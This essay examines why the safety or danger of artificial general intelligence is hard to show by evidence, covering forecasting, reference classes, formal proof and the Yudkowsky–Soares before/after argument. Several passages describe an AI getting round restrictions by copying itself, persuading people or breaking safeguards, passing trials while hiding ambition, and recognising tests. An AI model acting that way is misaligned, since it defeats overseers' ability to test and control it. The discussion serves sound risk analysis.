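# Why the safety of artificial general intelligence is hard to establish by evidence, and whether a clear line separates it from narrow AI

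## The argument from missing precedent and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI able to do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks that humans can do. The leading AI companies have made building one their goal, and researchers have long disagreed about whether such a system would be safe. Most of that dispute is about what an AGI would do. Part of it, though, is about evidence, and about what anyone could observe that would settle the matter. One argument holds that experience cannot settle it at present, because nothing like an AGI has existed before. In steps:

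1. To show from experience that a thing is safe, or that it is dangerous, one needs either similar past cases or a tested theory that covers the new one.
2. No non-biological general intelligence has existed.
3. No tested theory predicts how one would behave.
4. So nobody can at present demonstrate that an AGI would be safe, and nobody can demonstrate that it would be dangerous.

Versions of this argument appear in several places, and none is clearly the original. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) comes closest. Narayanan and Kapoor find only three ways a forecaster could justify to a sceptic a probability that AI causes human extinction: counting past cases, deducing the number from a reliable model of the world, or offering a personal judgement. They argue that no past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough to count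 and that no model covers it, which leaves only unsupported personal judgement. Their claim is narrower than the conclusion above, since they object only to using extinction probabilities in public policy. They also concede that the lack of comparable cases is "a matter of degree, not kind", and much of the argument's strength depends on the degree.

Everitt, Lea and Hutter made the same observation in passing in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018). They noted that experts agreed on little about when AGI would come or what would follow, and found this unsurprising because no similar event had happened before. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) likewise attributes part of the uncertainty to a lack of historical data.

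### What it takes to show that something is safe

In this argument, a precedent is a past case similar enough to a new one to support an inference about it. An empirical safety criterion is an observation, stated in advance, that would justify calling a system safe or dangerous with a stated confidence. Cars have both. In its 2026 figures, *Driver death rates remain high for small cars, models with powerful engines*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, reports an average of 37 driver deaths per million registered vehicle years (a vehicle year is one vehicle registered for one year). The Kia Rio had a rate of 170, and six models had a rate of zero.

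A record of zero deaths is informative here because IIHS does not rate a model until it has at least 100,000 vehicle years of exposure or at least 20 deaths. At the average rate, 100,000 vehicle years would produce 3.7 driver deaths. If deaths are independent of one another, the chance of seeing none is e^−3.7, or about 2.5%. A model with no deaths at that exposure is therefore probably safer than average. With many models on the list, though, a few zeros will be luck, and IIHS warns that the rates reflect how people drive a car as well as how its maker built it. IIHS also has a written rule for what counts as a precedent. The record of a 2023 car includes deaths in the same model from as early as 2020, provided the maker has not substantially redesigned it since.

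A new aircraft wing has no accident record, so a test standard provides the evidence of safety instead. Certification rules for airliners require the structure to bear one and a half times the greatest load that engineers expect in service, and the maker bends a real wing on a rig to show that it can. The rig test counts as evidence because engineers know from long experience of flight what loads a wing will meet, and they can use well-tested theories of materials to infer from a bent wing on the ground how one will behave in the air. A test supports conclusions only as far as the theory behind it applies. For example, IIHS crash tests send cars into a fixed barrier at 40 mph, so each car's weight determines the energy of its crash. The ratings can therefore compare two small cars, but not a small car with an SUV.

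If the argument is right, AGI has neither kind of support. There is no fleet of AGIs with a track record. Anyone can build a rough equivalent of a test rig by giving an AI system a set of tasks and watching what it does, but nobody has a tested theory that connects good behaviour on those tasks with good behaviour in the world by a far more capable system. Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2018 that researchers could only guess at the technology and structure of a future AGI, and that its behaviour might be hard to predict even from a blueprint. An empirical safety criterion for AGI would have to name an observation and attach a confidence to it, like the 2.5% for the car, and attaching the confidence is harder than naming the observation.

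The third premise includes the word "tested" because some theory does exist. Everitt and colleagues survey AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which states that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. They also describe an argument that agents with very different final goals would tend to want some of the same things along the way, such as more resources and their own survival. In *Ways to think about AGI*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans compares a lot of this kind of reasoning to theologians' attempts to deduce the nature of God from first principles, and writes that "you cannot create knowledge like that".

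That goes too far as a general rule. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give asteroid impact as a case where deduction helps. Nobody has observed a strike large enough to cause a global catastrophe, yet scientists can estimate the odds of one. They extrapolate from thousands of small impacts, and they use data from nuclear weapons tests to calculate how large an impact would throw up enough dust to ruin the world's harvests. The argument therefore holds only if theory is missing as well as precedent.

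### Narrow AI, AGI and where the terms came from

Some AI systems do have a safety record. In July 2026 IIHS reported that Waymo's driverless vehicles have crash rates 68% lower than those of human drivers. A driverless car uses narrow AI, which is competent in one task or a limited family of tasks. *Artificial general intelligence*, an overview from IEEE, the engineers' professional body, gives translation, protein structure prediction and game play as other examples. It defines AGI, by contrast, as a machine whose competence transfers to tasks outside those that people trained or engineered it for. A narrow system can build up a record because it does much the same job over and over. It is harder to say what record would cover a system that might take on any job.

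The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper on arms races that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. He used the term for AI systems, conscious or not, that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could do work in industry or the military that would otherwise need a human mind.

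The term spread independently of Gubrud's paper. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel gives this account in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (2011) and says he heard of Gubrud's paper only some years later. The term then in use was "strong AI", which the inventor Ray Kurzweil contrasted with "narrow AI". Goertzel and Pennachin disliked it, partly because philosophers already used "strong AI" for John Searle's hypothesis about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

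Goertzel also wrote that no real system is totally general, since each will be better at some kinds of problem than at others, though some are more general than others. If so, the claim "no AGI has existed" is true or false only relative to a cut-off, and people choose different cut-offs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers revised, requires human-level performance or better on most economically valuable work. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, some prominent computer scientists have argued that large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, already qualify. If they are right, the second premise is false, and AGI already has a record going back a few years.

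### What the conclusion leaves open

If the conclusion holds, neither side can demonstrate its position, though it is tempting for each to remember only the part that counts against the other.

"Not shown safe" describes the state of the evidence, while "shown unsafe" is a finding about the system that needs its own evidence. Before its trials, a new drug has not been shown safe, but nobody concludes that it is a poison. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws this distinction for AI tests, which sample only some tasks and conditions. The gaps in testing are a good reason to test more, but they do not show that a system has a capability nobody has observed. The paper also separates whether a system has a dangerous capability from whether it is inclined to use it harmfully, and a demonstration of danger would normally have to address both.

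People can also make the opposite mistake of treating "not shown dangerous" as "safe". *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) leans towards this mistake but stops short of it. Sixty years ago, the mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion, in which machines repeatedly design better machines. The paper argues that neither this self-improvement nor strategic misalignment (roughly, AI that schemes towards aims its makers did not intend) has appeared since, and that so long an absence should make people more sceptical of a near-term catastrophe. The form of this reasoning is sound, because absence of evidence counts to the extent that evidence would have appeared by now if the danger were real. But for most of those sixty years no machine was capable enough to show either thing, so their absence tells us rather little. The paper's account of the record also stops in December 2025.

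One disaster could show that AGI is dangerous, but showing that it is safe would take a long run of uneventful use or a theory good enough to replace that record. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that, as a result, it may be too late by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk.

Researchers can still say something about what "cannot be demonstrated", and people act on much less than demonstration. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a city that puts up earthquake-safe buildings even though an earthquake is fairly unlikely (the city does have a record of earthquakes to go on). Narayanan and Kapoor accept that past breakthroughs and catastrophes offer qualitative lessons, want forecasts of AI milestones, and say that governments should not do nothing. Loose comparisons can even produce numbers. A reference class is the set of past cases used to calculate a probability.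 In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) found that different choices of reference class put the chance of human extinction from AGI by 2070 anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. That range demonstrates nothing, but it would be informative to someone who had assumed the risk was either zero or near certain.

The argument also does not address who should carry the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on those who want to restrict AI development, because they think the state should not limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The legal paper *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also starts from disagreement but leans towards regulation. It puts AI among the risks whose very existence scientists dispute, and argues that the precautionary principle in international law could, in theory, require regulation even of those. A reader commenting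 on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay questioned their claim that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. If estimates of the risk are as unreliable as they say, it is hard to see how they can be confident of that. The objection seems fair as far as this essay goes, though they promise to argue for the claim elsewhere.

### Why the line between narrow and general AI matters here

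The second premise has to be limited to non-biological intelligence because general intelligence has already appeared at least once, in humans. The forum post *AGI as a new data point* counts *Homo sapiens* as the first case and AGI as the second, and supposes that general intelligence depends on a threshold of complexity within a suitable architecture. If that were right, human history would be a precedent of sorts. The argument can exclude that precedent only if the difference in material brings other differences with it, and some plainly would follow. Gubrud noted in 1997 that a machine and its software can be copied without twenty years of education, in numbers limited only by manufacturing.

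Today's AI models challenge the premise more than people do, because they are non-biological, somewhat intelligent, and able to do far more kinds of tasks than a chess program. Whether it matters that no AGI has existed depends on whether these models count as lesser cases of the same thing. IIHS faces a smaller version of this problem with cars, and it lets a 2020 car stand in for a 2023 one if the model was "not substantially redesigned". There is no agreed rule of that kind for AI. If ability forms a continuum, current models are partial precedents for later ones, and the second premise is true but gives the argument little support, much as it was once true that no 2023 Kia Rio had ever been on the road. If systems past some line behave differently in kind, the record of today's models may not apply to them, and the argument keeps its force.

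Everitt and colleagues described every AI of 2018 as confined to a rather narrow domain, but they also saw a trend towards generality. Driving is a more general task than chess, and DeepMind's AlphaZero had reached the top level in several board games. Gubrud expected AI systems to take unexpected forms as they developed and to bypass human equivalence. If so, there might never be a specific day when AGI arrived.

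A continuum between narrow and general AI would not settle the question of safety, however. Asteroids vary in size with no natural dividing line, yet an impact above a certain size is a global catastrophe. Scientists can reason about such impacts because they understand the physics. AI ability could likewise rise smoothly and still reach a point where failures do far more harm than before. The lack of a comparable theory would then matter more than the lack of precedent.

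Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the evidence is too thin for any probability of extinction to guide policy. Sceptics of the danger, as in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, read the record so far as evidence against a near-term catastrophe. Advocates of precaution hold that a possible catastrophe can justify action before anyone has proof. Others look for different precedents. Alex Flint's 2021 essay, as summarised in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), rests partly on the danger that rapid shifts in power have brought in the past. Some hold that AI differs in kind from everything before it, so no precedent applies, including the comforting ones. As *But AI is Different* puts it, "the precedent doesn't carry over". Gradualists think that today's systems are already early cases of AGI. The newsletter essay *agi (disambiguation)* expresses this view by contrasting AGI with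 nuclear weapons, "where you either have it or you don't".

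## Why there is no track record to calculate from, and what could replace one

To show that AGI is safe or dangerous, someone has to give a probability and justify it to a skeptic. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can yet do this for human extinction. They direct their argument at people who warn of extinction, but most of it applies equally to anyone who offers a very low probability as reassurance.

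### Counting past cases

People usually estimate a probability by counting past cases. An insurer finds drivers similar to a new customer and uses the share of them who crashed. But every customer is similar to several different groups, by age, by city and by type of car, and each group has its own crash rate. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem. It does little harm in car insurance, where Narayanan and Kapoor reckon the choice of data might shift an estimate by 20%, but it matters more for rarer events. They quote an example from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. In 2015, a forecaster could have treated Greece's possible exit from the euro as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Tetlock thinks counting still helps with events like that, but Narayanan and Kapoor think it fails for extinction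 by AI. People have compared that to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of those comparisons is relevant to the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

A formula cannot make up for the missing cases. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate a probability from a short record. If an event has happened s times in n trials, the rule gives (s+1)/(n+2) as the chance that it happens on the next one. The rule assumes that, before any trials, every underlying rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For AGI both s and n are zero, so the rule gives 1/2, which comes entirely from that assumption.

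That 1/2 only restates the starting assumption. The rule gives 1/2 to "the first AGI causes a catastrophe" and 1/2 to "it does not". If someone splits the possibilities into harmless, harmful and fatal, the three-way version of the rule gives 1/3 to each, so the chance of a fatal outcome depends on how many categories people use. The estimate would also fall slowly with experience. One AGI without a catastrophe would lower the chance of catastrophe to 1/3 and ten would lower it to 1/12, but it would take 998 to reach 1 in 1,000.

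Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, counted anyway, and the range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for human extinction by 2070 is the result. These are some of the classes behind it, with his figures for a fifty-year period:

| Reference class | What the percentage measures | Lowest to highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known threats of human extinction, such as asteroids, supernovas and bioweapons | Chance of extinction | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |
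| AI systems to date | Chance that a current system kills 8 billion people | 0 to 0.104% | 0.07% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance of extinction | 0.61% to 6.33% | 3.9% |
| Arrival of a much more capable species | Share of other species that died out | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |

The averages in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 1,200. Estimates within a single row also depend heavily on the method. No invention has yet wiped out humanity, so a raw count would give zero for the third row. Freitas-Groff uses a close relative of Laplace's rule, (s+½)/(n+1), which gives his lowest figure, 0.61%, for 81 inventions and no extinctions. Laplace's own rule would give 1.2%. He also calculates how high the true rate could be before the chance of such a long run of survival fell below 1%, which is 5.5% for the same case. The record is therefore compatible with any extinction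 rate from zero to about one in twenty inventions of this kind.

Another worry about any such record is that nobody would be alive to count a human extinction. Several authors have argued that this biases estimates, as survivorship bias does. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) argues that it does not. Even if Thomas is right, a few dozen inventions cannot establish that a risk is very small.

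Freitas-Groff responds to the objection that this method ends in "reference-class tennis", with each side arguing for the comparison it prefers. He says that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which ones a person needs to reach a high or low number. In his own results, worry rises with the weight given to what humans did to other animals. This seems a fair defence of the exercise as a starting point, which is all he claims for it. He calls the work rough and recommends adjusting the numbers by intuition afterwards.

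### Deducing the number, or asking forecasters

A reliable model of the world can take the place of past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a story in which Sherlock Holmes works out that a thief is smashing busts of Napoleon to find a jewel hidden in one of six, and so can calculate that the chance of catching the thief is exactly two in three. Forecasters have tried something similar for AGI. Several assumed that it would need about as much computation as a human brain, guessed how much that is, and worked out when computers would reach that level. The assumption and the guess are both shaky, and as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, neither has anything to do with whether people would lose control of AGI.

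That leaves personal judgement, where a probability measures how confident someone is. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* notes that the theory behind such probabilities requires only that a person's degrees of belief be consistent with one another. One person can therefore say 0.01% and another 50% without either breaking a rule.

The largest forecasting tournament on existential risk, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, brought together 169 people in 2022. Some were experts in particular risks, and others were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range predictions. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of that group ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%. A quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to make out on the organisers' chart, and only a quarter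 went above 1%. Participants had months to persuade each other and could win prize money for doing so, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found speculation of the sort anyone might offer, without quantitative models.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that when forecasters cannot justify their numbers, their track records cannot show whom to trust either. In their thought experiment, forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G reports a one-in-a-million event as one in a hundred. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only 1% of events. Even on those events, their average scores differ very little, while luck makes all scores vary widely. Being 95% sure that F comes out ahead would take about a hundred million forecasts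 under the logarithmic scoring rule, or about a trillion under the Brier score, which averages the squared errors. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating rare events.

That conclusion is too strong. The calculation assumes that F and G answer different questions. If both answer the same ones, luck cancels out wherever they agree, and the number needed drops to roughly a hundred thousand under either rule. Choosing the questions deliberately reduces it much further. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events, and 1% is right each time, the chance that none of them happens is about 5%. So a few hundred well-chosen questions could be enough to identify someone who badly overestimates rare events in general. The lack of a reference class is a bigger problem than the number of questions. Skill at forecasting one kind of rare event may not carry over to another,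 so these results could not show that the person is wrong about AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and people who already think extinction likely may be more inclined to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does better to err upwards. Because of where they place the burden of proof, Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons the estimates might be too low. Those reasons are also relevant to whether AGI has been shown to be safe.

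Some evidence has since emerged that forecasts about AI erred on the low side. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that had known answers. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts in the relevant field 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that anyone who does trust the extinction figures should prefer the superforecasters' lower ones. These results weaken that advice where AI is concerned, though the two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects. Accuracy on the short-range questions had no significant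 correlation with beliefs about long-range risk, so the track records did not show whose view of extinction to believe.

### Whether science could settle it

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, suspect that neither experiments nor models could make up for the lack of data. They study the weak version of what they call "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. The name comes from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true.

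They think nobody should run the experiment, because anyone not already confident that the hypothesis is false would be risking everyone's lives by testing it. Indirect experiments usually involve building more powerful AI, which adds to any risk there is. By Laplace's rule, one good outcome would also prove little.

So they turn to theory, and ask what a model would have to contain before anyone could learn from it. They compare this to a dispute about a rocket. Bob tells Alice that her rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model in which the Moon stands still cannot test Bob's argument, however accurate it is in other respects. They then take a common argument for extinction: people cannot specify their values perfectly, an AI with a slightly wrong goal has reason to take apart its surroundings for resources, humans depend on those surroundings, and a powerful enough AI would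 get round any restrictions. A useful model needs room for each of these steps, which gives a list of conditions:

- Human concepts such as "happy" or "harm" cannot be basic elements of the model. If the AI has two buttons labelled "help" and "harm", the problem of specifying help has already gone away.
- The AI must be able to alter or dismantle virtually any part of its environment.
- Some outcome must represent human extinction.
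- The AI must have at least one way round its restrictions. It might work through other agents that react flexibly, copy itself, break safeguards that are themselves part of the environment, or exploit something its designers did not know about.
- The model's makers must have tried to represent reality with reasonable accuracy.

A rigorous proof also requires that excellent experts could find near-optimal strategies in the model and show that they are near-optimal. The real world meets every condition except this one. Some variants of poker do allow such proofs, but a player in them can't take apart the environment for resources or cause human extinction. Each of the other conditions makes a model harder to solve, so Kovarik and colleagues suggest that a model with all of them may be too hard for anyone to analyse. If so, extinction by AI might be "invisible to existing scientific methods"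 whether or not the danger is real.

This claim is tentative. They show that their conditions are independent of one another and give examples of environments that fail them, but they do not prove that every model meeting all the conditions is too complex to solve. A model that failed only the last requirement could still be useful for experiments. The hypothesis also concerns AI with unlimited power to optimise, which they note may not be achievable. Still, anyone trying to prove that a powerful AI with a slightly wrong goal would leave humanity alone would face the same difficulty, because they would need a model with the same features.

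### Evidence that both sides expected

A 2026 forum post, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, tries to make the pessimistic case even for a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power. It calls a probability canonical if, given the evidence, all reasonable scientific frameworks produce about the same value. The chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact is canonical, because routine observations of orbits would lead everyone to a similar figure. The post argues that the chance of catastrophe from AI is not canonical, because the available evidence does not distinguish between the competing theories.

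The reasoning uses Bayes' rule. A person's odds after an observation are their earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under its rival. Suppose Ann thinks the odds of catastrophe are 1:9, a probability of 10%, and Ben thinks they are 9:1, or 90%. Another year passes without catastrophe. If such a year was equally likely whether AI eventually ends in disaster or turns out well, the likelihood ratio is 1, and Ann's and Ben's odds would stay the same even after a hundred such observations.

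Now suppose they see something three times as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Ann's odds become 3:9, or 25%, and Ben's become 27:1, or about 96%. They still disagree, but four independent observations of that strength would take Ann from 10% to 90%. The argument therefore depends on the likelihood ratio being close to 1, not on how far apart people start.

The post adds that people may not even agree on whether an event should raise or lower the odds. In its example, a company releases a model that finds many unknown security holes in software. One camp takes this as a sign that AI's abilities are growing faster than our control over them, and another as a warning that will prompt regulators to act in time. If Ben multiplies his odds by 3 and Ann divides hers by 3, he goes to 96% and she drops to under 4%, so the same event moves them further apart.

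The post argues that even a perfect reasoner could not avoid this by favouring simple theories, because simplicity depends on the language in which a theory is written. In the mathematics it uses, each extra bit of description halves a theory's starting weight, so a ten-bit difference changes the odds by a factor of about a thousand. A concept such as deceptive AI may be short in one framework and long in another, but the difference can be no larger than the length of the instructions for translating between them. The post connects this to partial identification, a concept from the econometrician Charles Manski, in which data narrow a quantity only to a range. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, applies that concept to decisions made when the evidence is consistent with several theories.

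The mathematical argument assumes that the competing theories about AI predict exactly the same observations up to the moment of disaster. If they do, those observations cannot separate them, but whether they do is a factual question. The post's further claim, that even a thousand years of safe AI would leave the question open, holds only for theories that predict no visible trouble before the disaster and don't specify when it is likely to happen. If a theory puts the risk from AI at 1% a year, the chance of surviving a thousand years is about 1 in 23,000, so a millennium of safety would all but refute it.

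Some people define existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The post also concludes that any workable test for this must misclassify some futures, because no finite stretch of history can rule out a later recovery. That is a good reason to avoid the definition, but it does not affect a forecast that no humans will be alive in 2100, which has a clear answer on a particular date.

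### Events that theory predicted in advance

Suppose astronomers on a planet that no large object has ever hit see a body the size of the Moon heading straight for them. They have no precedent, but they can still predict the outcome from what they know about gravity and energy. The forum post accepts cases like this, but argues that AGI is different because people do not agree on how it would behave, as they do on how an impact works.

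The first nuclear test is closer to AGI in one respect, because running it carelessly could have killed everyone. Physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that a bomb might start a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air and burn up the atmosphere. In a 1946 Los Alamos report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller compared the energy that fusion would add at each temperature with the energy that the hot gas would lose as radiation. They found that the losses always exceeded the gains, so the reaction would die out. But they called for further work, because the argument was complex and its experimental foundation was weak. The decision to explode the first bombs, the year before, had relied on earlier versions of the calculation.

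This shows that people can get good evidence of safety without a track record. They could in this case because everyone involved agreed that the balance between two quantities of energy would decide the matter, and laboratory measurements let them estimate both. Even then a theory can leave something out. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo test expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. For AGI, nobody has proposed a quantity that all sides accept as decisive. The atmosphere case is a good answer to the claim that unprecedented events are unpredictable in principle, but it gives little reassurance about AGI until someone proposes such a quantity.

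Another reply is that there is already plenty of evidence, because people who argue about AGI make concrete claims that anyone can compare with the world today, such as how training shapes an AI's behaviour, whether companies cut corners under competition and how quickly governments react. This seems right, so the likelihood ratio is unlikely to be exactly 1 for every observation. How far it is from 1 depends on whether the two sides would have made different predictions beforehand. In the tournament, accuracy about the near future was not associated with any particular view of the long-range risk, which is discouraging. But the 38 questions also covered hydrogen prices and carbon capture, and nobody chose them to separate theories of AI risk.

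### Taking the problem in pieces

If researchers cannot study the whole path to catastrophe, they can study parts of it. Kovarik and colleagues make this point and suggest that smaller questions might have models simple enough to solve. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes one such path: something hazardous happens, it has serious effects in the world, the effects spread widely, attempts to intervene fail, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and recovery fails too. Each step needs its own evidence, because evidence for one does not support the others.

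Dividing the path into steps is useful because a chain is no more probable than its least probable link, given the links before it. If researchers could show that an AI-caused disaster of a certain kind has at most a 1% chance of escaping all intervention, then extinction by that route has at most a 1% chance, even if they know nothing about the other steps. But a limit on one route does not limit the others, and the same paper describes another in which humans gradually lose control through delegation, with no initial disaster. Showing that AGI is safe would require a limit for every route, including those nobody has thought of, while showing that it is dangerous would require evidence for every link of at least one route.

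The forum post similarly proposes that rival camps agree in advance on an observable event that would have to come before a catastrophe, such as an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million of computing resources, and on whether that event should raise or lower everyone's estimates. This would produce the likelihood ratios that, according to the argument, are missing, and it is probably the most practical idea in the post. The definitions would need care. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, where forecasters gave a 96% chance that machines will match human intelligence before 2040. Because the question defines intelligence by performance in graduate exams, they agree with the forecast but think it matters little for policy.

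For terrorism, where the record is also thin, insurers use one process to develop scenarios, such as a car bomb in Atlanta, and another to estimate their frequency and losses. *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes the same separation for AI, partly so that a scenario's vividness does not inflate its estimated probability. This would help reduce exaggeration, but the people making the estimates would still need a source for their numbers.

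Forecasters who defend using percentages argue that they at least make disagreements visible, whereas words such as "negligible" and "unlikely" mean very different things to different readers. A series of percentages also shows how opinion responds to events. On Metaculus, the forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, two weeks before the invasion, while newspapers were still printing confident articles on both sides. Forecasters could draw on past wars for that question, and it was settled within weeks, so the example does little to support a figure for extinction by 2100.

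Giving estimates as numbers can also expose an inconsistency. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction by AI at one in a million, and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that blacks out a whole country at 1%. She says that after such an attack she would raise her estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. But a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is one in 100,000, so this scenario alone makes extinction ten times as likely as her original estimate. At least one of her three numbers is wrong, which nobody could have noticed if she had only said "very unlikely".

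A single percentage hides how much evidence is behind it. Someone might give a 50% chance of heads both for a coin they have tossed a thousand times and for one they have never seen. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends that policymakers consider other tools, mainly a pair of numbers called belief and plausibility. Belief is the weight of evidence for a claim, and plausibility is 1 minus the weight of evidence against it. With no evidence, belief in a catastrophe is 0 and its plausibility is 1, and the same goes for safety. That describes the absence of a track record much better than Laplace's 1/2 does. But a range from 0 to 1 is no help in deciding what to do, and people still have to act when the range is wide.

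### Whether proof could stand in for experience

A mathematical proof that an AGI is safe would remove the need for a track record. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that the laws of computation are an obstacle to such a proof. It relies mainly on Rice's theorem of 1953, which covers any property of a program's behavior, rather than its code, that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always correctly decide whether it has a given property of this kind.

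Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program behaves safely. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P and then does something unsafe if P finishes. The new program is safe exactly when P runs forever, so the checker could tell whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that, so no such checker can exist.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it still allows proofs about particular programs. A program that prints a zero and stops is easy to prove harmless, and much larger proofs exist. In 2009 the developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, completed a machine-checked proof that its code does what its specification requires. Engineers can also write software with a proof in mind and reject any design they cannot verify. An AI company needs to certify only the AGI it wants to release,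 not every possible one.

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a checker can in principle determine whether one fixed, finite system is safe, though in the worst case the computation would be impractically long. The paper focuses more on systems that rewrite themselves, and shows that no general method can tell from a system's current safety whether its next version will be safe. It concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can keep a certificate of safety, and classes such a system as narrow AI. By that definition, a model that can do every human job would count as narrow once its makers froze it, which is not what most people mean by "narrow".

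The result about self-modification also applies Rice's theorem, but to changes instead of programs, so it has the same gap. No method can judge every possible change, but a designer could build a system that adopts a change only when it comes with a proof of safety. The paper discusses measures of this kind and counts them as sacrifices because each gives up some generality, speed or exactness, though a developer might reasonably accept that loss.

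The harder problem for proof is deciding what to prove. The seL4 developers had a precise specification of what their code should do, but nobody has one for "does not harm people". For the same reason, Kovarik and colleagues insist that harm cannot be a basic element of a model. A proof about an AGI would also rest on assumptions about the hardware, the people who use it and the rest of the world. Kovarik and colleagues illustrate the risk with a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. It might persuade someone to act for it, build a helper without that order, or rub out the chalk. Someone could prove that the robot never crosses the line and still overlook all three. People would have to observe real systems to find out which assumptions fail in practice.

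## Whether tests on weaker systems tell us about stronger ones

Today's AI systems are weaker than AGI, so evidence from them is useful only if it carries over to stronger systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think it does not carry over to the case that matters most. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, thinks a lot of it will, as long as AI keeps improving gradually. All three expect AI to become powerful enough to do enormous damage, but they disagree about whether people will get useful warnings first.

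### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that alignment methods developed on weaker AI will have to work on superintelligence on the first try. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human, and alignment is the work of giving an AI the goals its developers intend. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, expands on the argument. In the period they call "before", no AI is powerful enough to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. In the period they call "after", an AI or a group of AIs could kill everyone if it preferred to. Developers can learn from a failure in the first period and try again, but a failure in the second kills the people who would have learned from it, so all the safe testing happens in the first.

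They illustrate this with a co-worker called Bob. Suppose you are considering making him dictator of your country, and you first try him out as mock dictator of your town. If he behaves well, you have learned little. In the town he can only abuse pretend power, in front of people who could beat him up and refuse him the real job. As a real dictator he could order the army to intimidate parliament. The trial would catch an ambitious Bob only if he was careless. An honest Bob and a patient, ambitious Bob would both pass, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1.

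Developers could improve the test by convincing an AI that it has a real chance to take over, watching what it does and training it not to take the chance. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only on an AI weak enough to fool, and they are worried about stronger ones. They add that an AI told it has a weapon is in a different position from one that has built a weapon and understands it in detail. Some current models already seem to recognise when they are being tested, which makes them harder to fool.

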